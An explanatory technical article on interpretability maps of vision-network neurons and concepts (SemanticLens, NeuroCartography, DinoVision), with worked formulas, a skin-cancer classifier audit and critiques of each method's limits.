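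Subtracting the similarity to the empty prompt removes similarity unrelated to the query. For example, neuron A might have a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "watermark" and 0.25 with the empty prompt, while neuron B has 0.28 and 0.15. B then ranks first, with a score of 0.13 compared with 0.05 for A.

Searches of ResNet50v2 found neurons for watermarks, bioluminescence and the harbour scenery of Hamburg. A search for "person" returned one neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin. The network used the dark-skin neuron to recognise steel drums, so its answers could depend on the skin colour of the person playing the drum.

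No neuron matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, which Dreyer and colleagues interpret as a gap in what the network has learned. But several neurons together could represent a breed even if none of them has that breed among the photographs that activate it most.

To test the labels, Dreyer and colleagues generated 40 synthetic photographs for each label and measured how strongly they activated the neuron. If $\bar a(k)$ is the average activation for label $k$, the score of that label is

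$$\phi=\frac{\bar a(k)-\min_t\bar a(t)}{\max_t\bar a(t)-\min_t\bar a(t)}$$

where $t$ runs over all the labels. If the averages range from 2 to 10 and the chosen label's photographs give 8, the score is 0.75. They compared SemanticLens with INVERT and CLIP-Dissect, two methods that label a neuron from its pattern of activations over a dataset.

| Labelling method | ResNet50v2, ImageNet categories | ResNet50v2, objects and their parts | VGG-13, ImageNet categories | VGG-13, parts, colours and textures |
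|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| INVERT | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| SemanticLens | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

SemanticLens did well on object parts, perhaps because it crops the photographs, but did clearly worse than the other methods on VGG-13, an older convolutional network. Scores also depended on the layer's depth. In the first block of ResNet50v2, its labels for parts, colours and textures scored 0.53, hardly better than the 0.51 of random labels, so there is little reason to trust labels on a map of an early layer.

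### Close in CLIP, but with different uses in the network

SemanticLens takes its distances from CLIP, whereas the earlier maps took theirs from the layer under study. It uses that layer only to choose and crop the photographs. Two neurons are close if CLIP gives their photographs similar vectors, regardless of how the network under study processes them.

Dreyer and colleagues give the example of stripes on a zebra and on a striped boarfish. The two patterns are similar in CLIP, but a network that must tell the animals apart may use a neuron for zebra stripes as evidence for "zebra" and a neuron for boarfish stripes as evidence against it. Deleting one because the map shows them side by side could then harm the network.

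The map also depends on how CLIP groups images. Dravilas and colleagues saw CLIP group pictures by artistic style, so neurons for quite different subjects might lie together if their strongest images are all drawings. To see how the studied network relates two neurons, one can correlate their activations over many photographs without using CLIP.

An outside measure does have the advantage that neurons from different layers or networks can share one map. Their activation vectors can't, because they have different units. To compare whole networks $M$ and $N$, Dreyer and colleagues find the closest neuron in $N$ for each neuron in $M$ and average the cosines:

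$$S_{M\to N}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{k\in M}\max_{j\in N}\cos(\vartheta_k,\vartheta_j)$$

The result depends on the direction. If $M$ has one neuron for dogs and $N$ has an identical one plus a neuron for trucks, $S_{M\to N}$ is 1. In the other direction, the truck neuron can only be matched to the dog neuron. If the cosine between them is 0.2, $S_{N\to M}$ is the average of 1 and 0.2, which is 0.6.

With DINOv2 vectors instead of CLIP vectors, the last layer of ResNet-50 matched that of one version of VGG-16 better than that of the smaller ResNet-34. The neurons also changed with training. The original ResNet-50 had a neuron for mop-like texture that it used for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat, while the differently trained ResNet50v2 had a separate neuron for the dog.

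### NeuroCartography: neurons that respond to the same photographs

The earlier *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) instead places neurons of InceptionV1 close together if they often respond strongly to the same photographs, even if they respond to different things in them. A neuron for dogs' faces should therefore lie near one for dogs' tails.

Their program finds the 200 photographs, out of 1.2 million, that activate each neuron most. For each photograph, it lists the neurons that have it in their top 200, shuffles the list and pairs up neighbours. It then learns a vector $V_i$ for each neuron by minimizing

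$$J=-\sum_{(i,j)}\left[\log\sigma(V_i\cdot V_j)+\sum_{m=1}^{10}\Big(\log\big(1-\sigma(V_i\cdot V_m)\big)+\log\big(1-\sigma(V_j\cdot V_m)\big)\Big)\right]$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and the ten neurons $m$ are random ones from the same layer. The first term pulls the vectors of paired neurons together. It adds 0.13 to the cost if their dot product is 2, and 2.13 if it is −2. The other terms push random neurons away. UMAP then projects the vectors onto a plane.

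One method can place two neurons together when the other places them apart. Few photographs contain both a zebra and a boarfish, so NeuroCartography has no basis for grouping the neurons that respond to their stripes. It does have a basis for grouping neurons for noses and eyes, because faces contain both. Dreyer and colleagues use noses and eyes to argue against comparing neurons by their activations, since the two neurons respond to different things. SemanticLens is more useful for finding neurons with a similar subject, and NeuroCartography for finding neurons that are active on the same images.

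On the NeuroCartography map, a few neurons for watermarks lay far from all the others. Park and colleagues explain that a watermark can appear on a picture of anything, so these neurons often respond together but don't regularly respond with any others. A separate grouping of neurons, based on where in a photograph they respond, also put several of the watermark neurons together, which supports their closeness to each other on the map but not how far they lie from the other neurons.

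Park and colleagues tested these groups, but not the map itself, on 244 online workers. Each question showed photographs for six neurons, usually five from one group and one intruder. Workers wrongly included the intruder 11.8% of the time for the program's groups and 6.1% of the time for groups researchers had picked by hand. When all six neurons were random, workers saw a pattern 30.6% of the time. People find common themes in unrelated photographs fairly easily, so a neuron's apparent theme on a map also needs checking.

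### Measuring clear, mixed and redundant neurons

Dreyer and colleagues define several measures of how easily a person can interpret a neuron. Clarity is the average cosine between the vectors $v_i$ of its $n$ crops:

$$I_{\text{clarity}}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

One neuron in a VGG-13 network responded to both flamingo feathers and sunsets. Suppose it had two crops of each, with a cosine of 1 between crops of the same subject and 0 between crops of different subjects. Two of the six pairs would have a cosine of 1, so the neuron's clarity would be 0.33.

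Polysemanticity measures whether a neuron responds to several unrelated things. The program divides the crops into two clusters and adds up the vectors in each. The score is 1 minus the cosine between the two sums. The feathers and sunsets would score 1 because their vectors are at right angles. Since the program always makes two clusters, even a neuron with a single theme usually scores somewhat above 0.

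A layer's redundancy is the average of each neuron's cosine similarity to the most similar other neuron. If two of three neurons have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with each other, and the third's highest similarity to either is 0.3, the layer's redundancy is the average of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which is 0.7.

Dreyer and colleagues recruited more than 218 online workers to test whether the measures agree with human perception. In the similarity study, people saw three groups of ten crops, two from one neuron and one from another. They had to pick the odd group and rate how similar it was to the other two. In other studies, people rated how clear a group was or counted its themes. The measures correlated with people's answers at above 0.74.

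The workers found the odd group in 85.6% of cases, while a comparison of the vectors found it in more than 97%. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the measures can be more reliable than people, though they add that online workers often hurry. But the correct answer was the group from a different neuron, so the 97% measures how well the vectors separate two neurons' photographs, not how well they match human judgements of similarity. The analysis kept only 59 of 108 sets of answers, after removing people with low accuracy or inconsistent ratings, so the correlations describe fairly careful participants.

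By these measures, convolutional ResNets had clearer neurons than vision transformers. Part of the difference may come from the cropping, since CRP doesn't yet work for transformers and the researchers used a rougher method for them. A comparison within one design is more convincing. Training a ResNet-34 with a penalty on strong activations raised its clarity from 45% to 60%, and lowered polysemanticity from about 92% to 67% and redundancy from 84% to 45%. The penalty didn't always help, and in one VGG-13 network redundancy rose slightly.

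### An audit of a skin-cancer classifier

A neuron's position doesn't show whether the network relies on it. To find out, Dreyer and colleagues use CRP a second time, tracing a category's score back to the neurons that contributed to it. They then compare the important neurons with a list of things the network should use and a list of things it shouldn't.

For the ImageNet category "ox", ResNet50v2 relied on neurons for horns and fur, but also on neurons for carts, palm trees and Indian people. The researchers tested this with generated pictures that contained these things but no ox. With only one of them, the score for "ox" stayed clearly below the score for pictures of real oxen. With all three, "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. For 26 other categories, some important neurons always responded to background or other spurious features, such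 as snow for "shovel".

The medical audit examined a VGG-16 network that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin conditions. The data came from ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 close-up photographs of skin. Dreyer and colleagues replaced the general CLIP with a version trained on skin lesions, and used 20 photographs per neuron because the test set had only 2,533. Their list of valid features followed the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use as a guide: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution.

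On the UMAP map, neurons that matched "melanoma" lay at the bottom left and those that matched "regular" at the bottom right. Some neurons responded to real signs of melanoma, such as a blue-white veil, while others responded to rulers, blue plasters or reddened skin. The network used plasters and red skin strongly as evidence against melanoma, and used rulers slightly more as evidence for it than against it.

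The researchers tried two repairs. The first deleted 40 of the 512 neurons in the last layer before the output, those with labels such as "ruler". The second retrained the network after removing photographs with these artefacts and pasting artefacts at random into the rest. Both raised accuracy on clean photographs. For melanoma, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

The difference appeared when they added artefacts to clean test photographs. Under a reddish tint, the accuracy of the network with deleted neurons still fell by more than 20% on photographs without melanoma. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive. The drop is odd, because the audit had linked red skin to the answer "other", which is correct for these photographs. It may have happened because a tint over the whole picture also changes the colour of the lesion.

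The audit found real faults, but deleting the neurons it identified didn't fix those faults. The remaining 472 neurons evidently still carried information about the artefacts. Some may have responded to red skin too weakly for it to appear in the 20 photographs that activated them most.

### Weaker responses and mixed neurons

SemanticLens places a neuron by the 30 photographs that activate it most, which are 0.06% of a dataset of 50,000. A neuron that responds most to sunsets might also respond at half strength to thousands of photographs of oranges, and SemanticLens would still place it with other sunset neurons. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), which introduced CRP, warns that a strongly activating image need not represent a neuron's function, and cites adversarial examples, which are images with small deliberate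 changes that mislead a network.

Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the examples define a concept well, which may not always be true. In the skin-cancer network, the twentieth photograph still activated a neuron at more than 40% of its maximum on average, so the examples covered a fair part of the upper range. The relevance scores also help because CRP can compute them for any photograph, including one that activates the neuron weakly. The test with generated photographs helps less because it only checks whether a label's pictures activate the neuron more than those of other labels. A neuron could pass this test while also responding to oranges.

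Using more photographs doesn't reliably solve the problem. For the ResNets, the labels stopped improving at about 20 photographs. For VGG networks, the labels got worse with more photographs when the program ranked them by their strongest response at any position, but label quality stayed fairly stable when it ranked them by their average response over all positions. Dreyer and colleagues suggest weighting the photographs by activation, which might reduce the noise but would give weak responses even less influence.

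Another solution is to describe a neuron by its response to every image. *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning* (2022) describes a map in which each neuron's vector lists its highest activation on each test image, and PCA projects these vectors onto a plane. Järve and colleagues (2026) similarly compare features by their rankings of 50,000 photographs. These descriptions include weak responses, but they can't distinguish a neuron that detects noses from one that detects eyes if noses and eyes always appear together.

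People succeeded at Colin and colleagues' clicking task, which suggests the images that activate a neuron most are still informative, although participants also had other aids. Their success doesn't show whether a weak response has the same cause as a strong one.

Mixed neurons cause a different error. If a neuron responds to both feathers and sunsets, the average of its crops may resemble neither, so the map may place it among unrelated neurons. Mixed cells in an activation atlas have the same problem. The polysemanticity score can flag such a neuron, but the map still shows it as a single point. Drawing one point for each cluster of its crops would be more accurate.

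It can also be hard to say whether a neuron is mixed. One neuron in ResNet-50 responded to burritos and to German shorthaired pointers, which have spotted coats. Dreyer and colleagues describe it as responding to spotted texture. CLIP probably places burritos far from dogs, so the measure could count two subjects even though the neuron responds to one pattern.

Park and colleagues say that NeuroCartography can't split mixed neurons either, and mention a known neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The problem may come from using neurons as the points. Dreyer and colleagues note that their method also works with concept vectors from sparse autoencoders, which tend to mix fewer subjects.

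## DinoVision: a map of 32,000 concepts in DINOv2

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to extract 32,000 concept vectors from DINOv2, and published them as an interactive map called DinoVision. They describe it as the largest interpretability demonstration to date for a general-purpose vision network. Each concept vector can combine many neurons, so the map doesn't depend on each neuron having a single subject. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, so there is no list of training categories to suggest in advance what its concepts might be. Other programs use its vectors to guide robots, outline objects and estimate depth.

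DinoVision had a forerunner in 2024, a public library of the features that a sparse autoencoder had found in CLIP's vectors for 1.4 million images, with a flat map of the top 1,000 features. CLIP supplied only one vector per image, so the library couldn't show where in an image a feature was active. DinoVision can show this because it starts from vectors for single patches.

### Image tokens

DINOv2 is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of vectors called tokens. The version that Fel and colleagues studied has one token for each patch in a 16 by 16 grid, a CLS token, and four register tokens. The CLS and register tokens belong to no patch, and the network can use the registers to store information about the whole scene. Each image therefore produces 261 activation vectors of 768 numbers, and the 1.4 million ImageNet photographs in the study produce about 365 million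 vectors.

In each layer, a step called self-attention updates every token with a weighted average of information from the other tokens. By the last layers, a token that started from a patch of grass can therefore also carry information about a rabbit elsewhere in the photograph.

### A dictionary with eight active concepts per token

The sparse autoencoder rewrites each token $a$ as a sum of concept vectors $d_k$ from a shared dictionary:

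$$a\approx\hat a=\sum_{k=1}^{32{,}000}z_k\,d_k,\qquad z_k\ge 0,\quad\text{at most 8 of the } z_k \text{ above } 0$$

The number $z_k$ is the strength of concept $k$ in that token. A small network called the encoder computes the strengths, and training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimize the squared error $\|a-\hat a\|^2$.

Giving a dictionary more entries than tokens have dimensions can reduce the number of entries needed to describe a token. Suppose tokens had only two numbers and the dictionary held (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The token (3, 4) is 3 times the first entry plus 4 times the second, or just 5 times the third. The third entry is useful if tokens like this one are common.

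Fel and colleagues measured the quality of the reconstruction by the share of variance it captures:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum\|a-\hat a\|^2}{\sum\|a-\bar a\|^2}$$

where $\bar a$ is the average token. The result was above 88%. This figure only means something together with the limit of eight, since a dictionary without a limit could reconstruct every token perfectly and reveal nothing. The map has no points for whatever is in the remaining variance.

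Ordinary sparse autoencoders have a further problem: two training runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries. A map of one run would then partly show an accident of training. Fel and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping every concept vector within the range of real activations. They sorted the tokens into 128,000 groups with k-means, and required each concept vector to be a weighted average of the group means $c_j$:

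$$d_k=\sum_j s_{kj}\,c_j,\qquad s_{kj}\ge 0,\quad\sum_j s_{kj}=1$$

For example, if the group means are (4, 0) and (0, 2), weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give the concept vector (3, 0.5). All the possible averages form the convex hull of the group means, which does not include (5, 5). This constraint makes the dictionary more repeatable and keeps out directions far outside anything DINOv2 produces.

### What a click on the map shows

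DinoVision uses UMAP to place the 32,000 concept vectors on a plane. It puts near neighbours in DINOv2's own space close together, whereas SemanticLens takes its distances from CLIP. According to *DinoVision* (2025), a guide by Harvard's Kempner Institute, which hosts the tool, larger points mark concepts that are active more often and more strongly. Lines can connect concepts that are regularly active in the same places.

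Clicking a point opens example photographs with a heatmap of the 16 by 16 grid, in which redder patches have stronger activation. The CLS and register tokens appear below the grid. The tool also shows synthetic pictures. A program makes each one by taking a photograph that strongly activates the concept and adjusting it in 1,024 steps to increase the activation.

Fel and colleagues warn users to interpret the map's large-scale clusters with caution, because UMAP doesn't preserve large-scale structure well. The display also has a slider for the minimum distance between points, so the spacing partly depends on the user's setting.

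Browsing the map suggested that some concepts were active only on register tokens. To check this, Fel and colleagues averaged each concept's activation at each of the 261 tokens over all the images, then used entropy to measure how evenly it was spread across the tokens. A concept equally active everywhere scores 8.03 bits, and one active on a single token scores 0. The results confirmed that hundreds of concepts were exclusive to the registers, and only one to the CLS token. The register concepts represent properties of the whole picture, such as its lighting, motion blur, artistic style or distortion from a wide-angle lens. Three other concepts were active across the entire dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

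### Concepts for recognising, outlining and judging depth

To find out which concepts matter for a task, Fel and colleagues used linear probes, simple readouts that compute each output as a weighted sum of a token's 768 numbers. If $w_j$ holds the weights for output $j$ and $\bar z_k$ is the average strength of concept $k$ over all tokens, the concept's importance for that output is

$$\bar z_k\,(d_k\cdot w_j)$$

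A concept with an average strength of 0.2 and a dot product of 3 has an importance of 0.6. A rarer concept with an average strength of 0.01 and a dot product of 10 has an importance of only 0.1.

They did this for three tasks: naming the ImageNet category, dividing a photograph into labelled regions (segmentation), and estimating how far away each part of a scene is. When they coloured the map by importance, the concepts for naming categories were scattered over much of it, while those for segmentation and depth were in more compact areas. Fel and colleagues point out that naming categories probably uses more of the dictionary because it has so many outputs, so the wide scatter may be weak evidence about recognition itself.

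The 50 most important concepts for segmentation were all active along the borders of objects. One was active along animal ears, another along the edges of towers, and another along the spines of sea urchins. The concepts formed a tight cluster on the map, although a person sorting these photographs by subject would separate them. Without a heatmap, a viewer looking at the whole photographs would miss the similarity.

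Fel and colleagues altered photographs in five ways and recorded how the activation of the top 100 depth concepts changed. The alterations smoothed away shadows, blurred fine detail, kept mainly the lines and geometric patterns, preserved contours, or warped the perspective. The concepts fell into three groups. One responded to perspective, such as lines that converge in the distance, another to shadows and gradual changes of light, and the third to changes between sharp and blurred texture. Many concepts responded to a mixture of these cues. DINOv2 was not trained to estimate depth, but these are the same cues people use to judge depth with one eye closed.

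These three groups, however, come from a separate UMAP map, on which concepts are close if the alterations affect them in similar ways, even if their vectors in DINOv2 are quite different. A PCA map of the vectors for the 500 most important depth concepts showed two groups instead of three. Fel and colleagues suggest that these two groups may reflect the different cues, but the groups only partly match the cues.

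### Checks on the full vectors

The compact areas for segmentation and depth could have been another effect of UMAP, so Fel and colleagues compared the concepts in all 768 dimensions. They took the 100 most important concepts for each task and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair. These pairs were clearly more similar than random pairs from the dictionary.

They also used singular values to calculate how many dimensions each set of 100 concepts fills. A table of 100 vectors of length 1 has 100 singular values of 1 if the vectors are all perpendicular to one another, or one singular value of 10 and 99 of 0 if they are identical. The faster the values fall, the fewer dimensions the set fills. The values fell faster for all three tasks than for random sets of concepts, and fastest for segmentation and depth. A PCA map of the top 500 segmentation concepts showed them along an arc, and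 a map of 500 random concepts showed no pattern.

The groupings by task are therefore real features of the full space, though the way Fel and colleagues chose the concepts probably explains part of the result. Concepts score higher on importance when their vectors have a large dot product with the probe's weights, and vectors that point partly towards the same weights also point partly towards each other. If each vector has a cosine of 0.5 with one output's weights and is otherwise random, the vectors' cosines with each other average 0.25. Choosing concepts the same way for a made-up output with random weights would show how much of the similarity comes from the selection alone.

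The border concepts have the strongest support, because their shared role was visible in the photographs and wasn't used in the selection. But Fel and colleagues cite the absolute cosine for them, which ignores the sign, so it would also be high for two concepts that point in opposite directions and are as far apart as possible. The checks don't cover the gaps between the areas for different tasks or the three groups of depth cues.

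### Distances between concept vectors

For two vectors of length 1 at an angle $\theta$, the squared L2 distance is twice the cosine distance, or $2-2\cos\theta$:

| Angle between the vectors | Cosine | L2 distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 180° | −1 | 2 | 2 |

Two unrelated concepts usually have nearly perpendicular vectors, so they lie about 1.41 apart. In 768 dimensions, only 768 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Fel and colleagues searched for the most even arrangement of 32,000 directions, which took six hours on a specialised chip. In the best one they found, every pair of directions had a cosine between −0.066 and 0.066, so by the formula above, all the distances lie between 1.37 and 1.46.

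Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network stores its concepts as a large set of nearly perpendicular directions, with few active at once. A flat map of such a set would show almost no structure, because every concept would be about equally far from every other. DINOv2's dictionary only partly fits the hypothesis. Most pairs of concepts are nearly perpendicular, but the dictionary also has small, tight clusters, and it contains more strongly aligned pairs than either evenly spread or random directions would. UMAP can use the distances between concepts to group them into clusters, but those distances provide very little basis for arranging the clusters, which are all about 1.41 apart, the distance between perpendicular directions of length 1. This is a further reason to ignore the map's large-scale layout.

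The clusters may come partly from how the autoencoder was trained, not only from DINOv2. DINOv2's tokens vary more along some directions than others, and an autoencoder trained to reduce squared error can reduce it most by putting many concept vectors where the variation is greatest. A different training objective might have produced more or less clustering in the same layer.

The concept vectors also don't align with single neurons. Fel and colleagues used a score that is 1 for a vector with all its weight on one neuron and about 0.2 for a random vector. DINOv2's concepts scored slightly above the random level, so a map of this layer's neurons would not have a point for each concept.

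### White shirts and black shirts

Some pairs of concepts point in nearly opposite directions. In one pair, one concept is active for white shirts and the other for black shirts. Other pairs include vertical and horizontal lines, and a person on the left and a person on the right. Such pairs are a small part of the dictionary, and Fel and colleagues selected these examples.

The white-shirt concept is thus almost 2 away from the black-shirt concept, but only about 1.41 from an unrelated concept, perhaps one for bridges. Concepts that a person would call closely related can therefore be far apart in the layer. The two shirt concepts are about as far apart as two vectors of length 1 can be, because they point in nearly opposite directions along a single axis that represents the colour of a shirt.

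The map can't show by distance that two concepts are opposites. UMAP links each concept only to its nearest neighbours, and a concept's opposite is the farthest from it, so the two shirts may land anywhere relative to each other. Someone searching for related concepts should look at both ends of the ranking by cosine similarity, or rank by its absolute value and then check the sign. Fel and colleagues warn that programs that search or group by cosine similarity can mistake opposites for unrelated features.

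The dictionary probably stores such opposites as two concepts because the autoencoder doesn't allow a strength $z_k$ to be negative. A single vector can therefore represent "whiter" but not "less white", which needs its own entry. This doesn't show whether DINOv2 itself represents the two colours as one scale or as two separate subjects.

### Concepts that are active together

One might expect concepts that are often active together to have similar vectors. To test this, Fel and colleagues gave each pair of concepts a co-activation score, the sum over all tokens $t$ of the product of their strengths:

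$$C_{kl}=\sum_t z_{tk}\,z_{tl}$$

If two concepts have strengths of 2 and 1 on one token, 0 and 3 on the next, and 1 and 0 on the last, their score is 2, because only the first token has both. The correlation between these scores and the concepts' dot products was 0.28, so similarity of direction accounts for only about 8% of the variation in co-activation.

Even this weak relation could come from the method. Multiplying each score by the matching dot product and adding up all the pairs gives

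$$\sum_{k,l}C_{kl}\,(d_k\cdot d_l)=\sum_t\Big\|\sum_k z_{tk}\,d_k\Big\|^2$$

The right side is the total squared length of the reconstructed tokens, which is always positive and must be large if the reconstruction is good. Fel and colleagues therefore suggest that any method that rebuilds activations as weighted sums may produce some positive relation.

The lines on DinoVision's map mark the strongest links between concepts that are active together. They form a tangle across the whole map instead of joining neighbours, which also suggests that being active together is only weakly related to having similar vectors. The relation may be weak partly because an autoencoder limited to eight concepts per token gains little from using two nearly identical ones. For example, the concepts for a rabbit's ear and the fur around it might often be active in the same token and still have perpendicular vectors.

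DinoVision places concepts close together if their vectors are similar, and draws lines between concepts that are used together. NeuroCartography would arrange these concepts differently, because it places neurons together if they respond to the same photographs.

### "Elsewhere" concepts

In a November 2025 post, Fel and colleagues report that two concepts tend to dominate how DINOv2's tokens support each ImageNet category. One is active on the object, such as a rabbit. The other, which they call an "Elsewhere" concept, is active nearly everywhere except on the object, but only if the photograph contains the object.

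A viewer who clicks on such a point sees photographs of rabbits in which the grass, the fence and the sky are red and the rabbit isn't. The obvious label would be "background", and it would be wrong. Fel and colleagues checked this with RISE, a method that covers random parts of a photograph and records how the activation changes. The importance of position $i$ is the average activation over the masks $m$ that leave it visible:

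$$\Gamma_i=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x\odot m)\mid m_i=1\right]$$

Here $f(x\odot m)$ is the concept's activation for the masked photograph. If the activation averages 0.8 when the rabbit's head is visible and 0.5 when a given patch of grass is visible, the head matters more. In explanations that each used 8,000 masked copies, the object was consistently the most important region, although the concept was active outside it.

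Fel and colleagues interpret this as a kind of negation, in which the patch is not the rabbit but there is a rabbit in the image. They also mention a simpler reading, in which the network spreads evidence for the category over tokens outside the object. The masking test fits both readings, because it shows that the rabbit drives the activation but doesn't show whether DINOv2 represents anything like the word "not".

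Either way, the pattern could help the classifier, which averages all the patch tokens and combines the result with the CLS token. A rabbit that covers 40 of the 256 patches contributes only 16% of that average, so placing evidence for "rabbit" on the other 216 patches makes that evidence much stronger in the average. Fel and colleagues suggest that this would also help when something partly hides the animal, though they didn't test this directly.

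An "Elsewhere" concept's position on the map is correct because it comes from the concept vector, but a viewer would be mistaken to explain that position by what the red patches show. Two "Elsewhere" concepts could have similar vectors even if their red patches look nothing alike, such as the grass under a rabbit and the snow under a fox.

### The most active patch need not be the cause

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) examined the same problem in CLIP. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer of a large CLIP transformer, using 500 million patches from ImageNet. For most features, the most strongly activating patches showed the feature's subject, such as a face, but for others the active patches were scattered over the image with no clear theme.

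Their method, CaFE (Causal Feature Explanation), traces one activation of a feature back through the autoencoder and the transformer to the patches of the original image, and scores each patch's contribution. One feature, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but CaFE traced this activation to spilled pills. The feature was active only if the photograph also contained a frowning face. Another feature seemed to respond to open mouths but also required eyes and a nose.

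To test these scores, Han and colleagues started from a blank image and inserted patches from the photograph one at a time, beginning with the highest score. If the scores identify the patches that cause the activation, it should return after a few insertions. For example, an ordering that restores 60%, 90% and 100% of the activation after one, two and three patches averages 83%, while one that restores 10%, 20% and 100% averages 43%. The researchers compared CaFE's ordering with the simple one that begins with the most active patches.

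CaFE's ordering restored the activation much faster in all the layers tested. It was slightly better even for features whose active patches did show their subject. AttnLRP, which accounts for how self-attention moves information between tokens, was the best of the four methods tested for tracing contributions.

Han and colleagues also looked through the first 100 features in each layer and counted those whose most active patches didn't match their causes. Such features were rare before layer 9, where all of them were active only on the CLS token. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. This increase is expected, since each layer mixes in more information from other patches. The exact figure is less certain, because the researchers judged only 100 features themselves and admit their judgement was subjective. Even if those 100 were a random sample, the true share could easily be 8% or 20%.

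The insertion test uses images of a few patches on a blank background. These are unlike any photograph that CLIP learned from, so a feature may respond to them in unusual ways. But the test used such images for both orderings, so this doesn't explain the large difference between the two.

For most features, the red patches are a reasonable first guess at what activates them. But DinoVision's concepts come from the end of a transformer, where this guess is least reliable, and the 14% figure from CLIP may not hold for DINOv2. Before naming a concept, a user can cover the red patches and run the photograph through DINOv2 again. If the concept stays active on nearby tokens, something other than the covered patches is activating it.

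### Concepts as regions around typical examples

Fel and colleagues doubted that nearly perpendicular directions fully describe the representation, because they had found clusters and opposite pairs. They also looked at the tokens of single photographs without the dictionary. A common way to display these is to run PCA on one image's patch tokens and show the first three components as red, green and blue. The colours followed the outlines of objects and changed smoothly within them.

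Position alone doesn't explain why neighbouring patches have similar colours, although their tokens do record similar positions. Fel and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict a token's position from its vector. The decoders could recover the exact position up to layer 8, but accuracy then collapsed, and by the last layers the positional information occupied only about two dimensions. When the researchers removed those dimensions from the tokens of a rabbit photograph, the colours still followed the animal's outline. Some smoothness is expected even without positional information, because neighbouring patches tend to show similar things.

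Their proposal is that a token is a sum of several blends, and each blend mixes a few typical examples, which they call archetypes. A token on a rabbit might combine a blend of animals that is mostly rabbit, a blend of colours that is mostly brown, and a blend of textures that is mostly fluffy. In symbols, if $S$ is the small set of active groups and $T_i$ lists the archetypes $a_j$ in group $i$,

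$$x=\sum_{i\in S}\;\sum_{j\in T_i}z_{ij}\,a_j,\qquad z_{ij}\ge 0,\quad\sum_{j\in T_i}z_{ij}=1$$

In a hypothetical layer with two numbers per token, the animal group has a rabbit at (0, 0) and a fox at (4, 0), and the colour group has white at (0, 0) and brown at (0, 2). A token that is one quarter fox and half brown is at (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1). The possible tokens fill a rectangle 4 wide and 2 high. Adding every point of one shape to every point of another is called a Minkowski sum, so Fel and colleagues named their idea the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. It draws on the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who described concepts as regions in which anything between two members is also a member.

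If this hypothesis is right, the choice of distance would matter more. On the usual view, "fox" is the direction (1, 0), and a token at (8, 0) is twice as fox-like as one at (4, 0). On the new view, (4, 0) is the typical fox and (8, 0) is outside the region that real images reach. The two tokens are 4 apart by L2 distance, but their cosine distance is 0, so a map based on angles alone would treat them as the same. The hypothesis might also explain why strengthening a concept inside a network often helps only up to a point.

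The main theoretical argument comes from self-attention. A transformer has several attention heads, each of which outputs a weighted average of a set of vectors with weights that add up to 1. The layer then transforms each head's output linearly and adds the results. For $H$ heads with weights $\alpha_{hj}$, vectors $v_{hj}$ and linear transformations $W_h$, the output is

$$y=\sum_{h=1}^{H}W_h\sum_j\alpha_{hj}\,v_{hj}$$

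which has exactly the form of the hypothesis, with one group of archetypes per head. The proof is sound, but it treats the vectors $v_{hj}$ as given. In DINOv2 they are computed from the tokens of the current image, so they change from one photograph to the next. The proof doesn't show that all images share one set of archetypes, which a stable concept of "rabbit" would need. A transformer layer also adds its input back to the result and applies a non-linear step, and neither is part of this argument.

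Fel and colleagues offer three observations from DINOv2's last layer. In the first, they moved in a straight line from one token to another and found that the points along the way were soon far from any real token. A path that hopped between near neighbours stayed close to the data, but this is almost inevitable for a path made of real tokens. The straight-line result is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of such regions contains every straight line between its points, as the rectangle does. Fel and colleagues account for this by assuming that different images use different groups, which makes the whole space a collection of such shapes with gaps between them.

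For the same reason, a concept vector may not lie near any real activation, even though it must be an average of them. The average of two distant activations lies on the straight line between them, where there may be no real activations.

For the second observation, they rebuilt the tokens of each image as weighted averages of about ten archetypes, each itself an average of real tokens. The error was no higher than the sparse autoencoder's, which is impressive for so strict a method. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the archetypes were fitted to one image at a time, while the autoencoder uses the same dictionary for every image. If an image's tokens vary along only a few dimensions, many methods could rebuild them from ten well-chosen vectors.

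Third, archetypes tended to be active in groups. When Fel and colleagues sorted the table of co-activations by cluster, bright blocks appeared along its diagonal. But sorting by cluster tends to produce blocks in any table, and the dictionary's 32,000 concepts had shown no such clear groups. Sorting a shuffled version of the table the same way would show how much of the pattern is real.

Fel and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say that other geometries could produce the same patterns. They tested only one network and don't claim to have refuted the linear representation hypothesis. They also prove that a layer's activations don't determine which groups exist. For example, the rectangle's width of 4 could come from one pair of archetypes 4 apart, or from two pairs, 1 and 3 apart, whose contributions add up. Both produce the same set of tokens, and therefore the same distances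 and map. To tell them apart, a researcher would need the attention weights and the activations of earlier layers.
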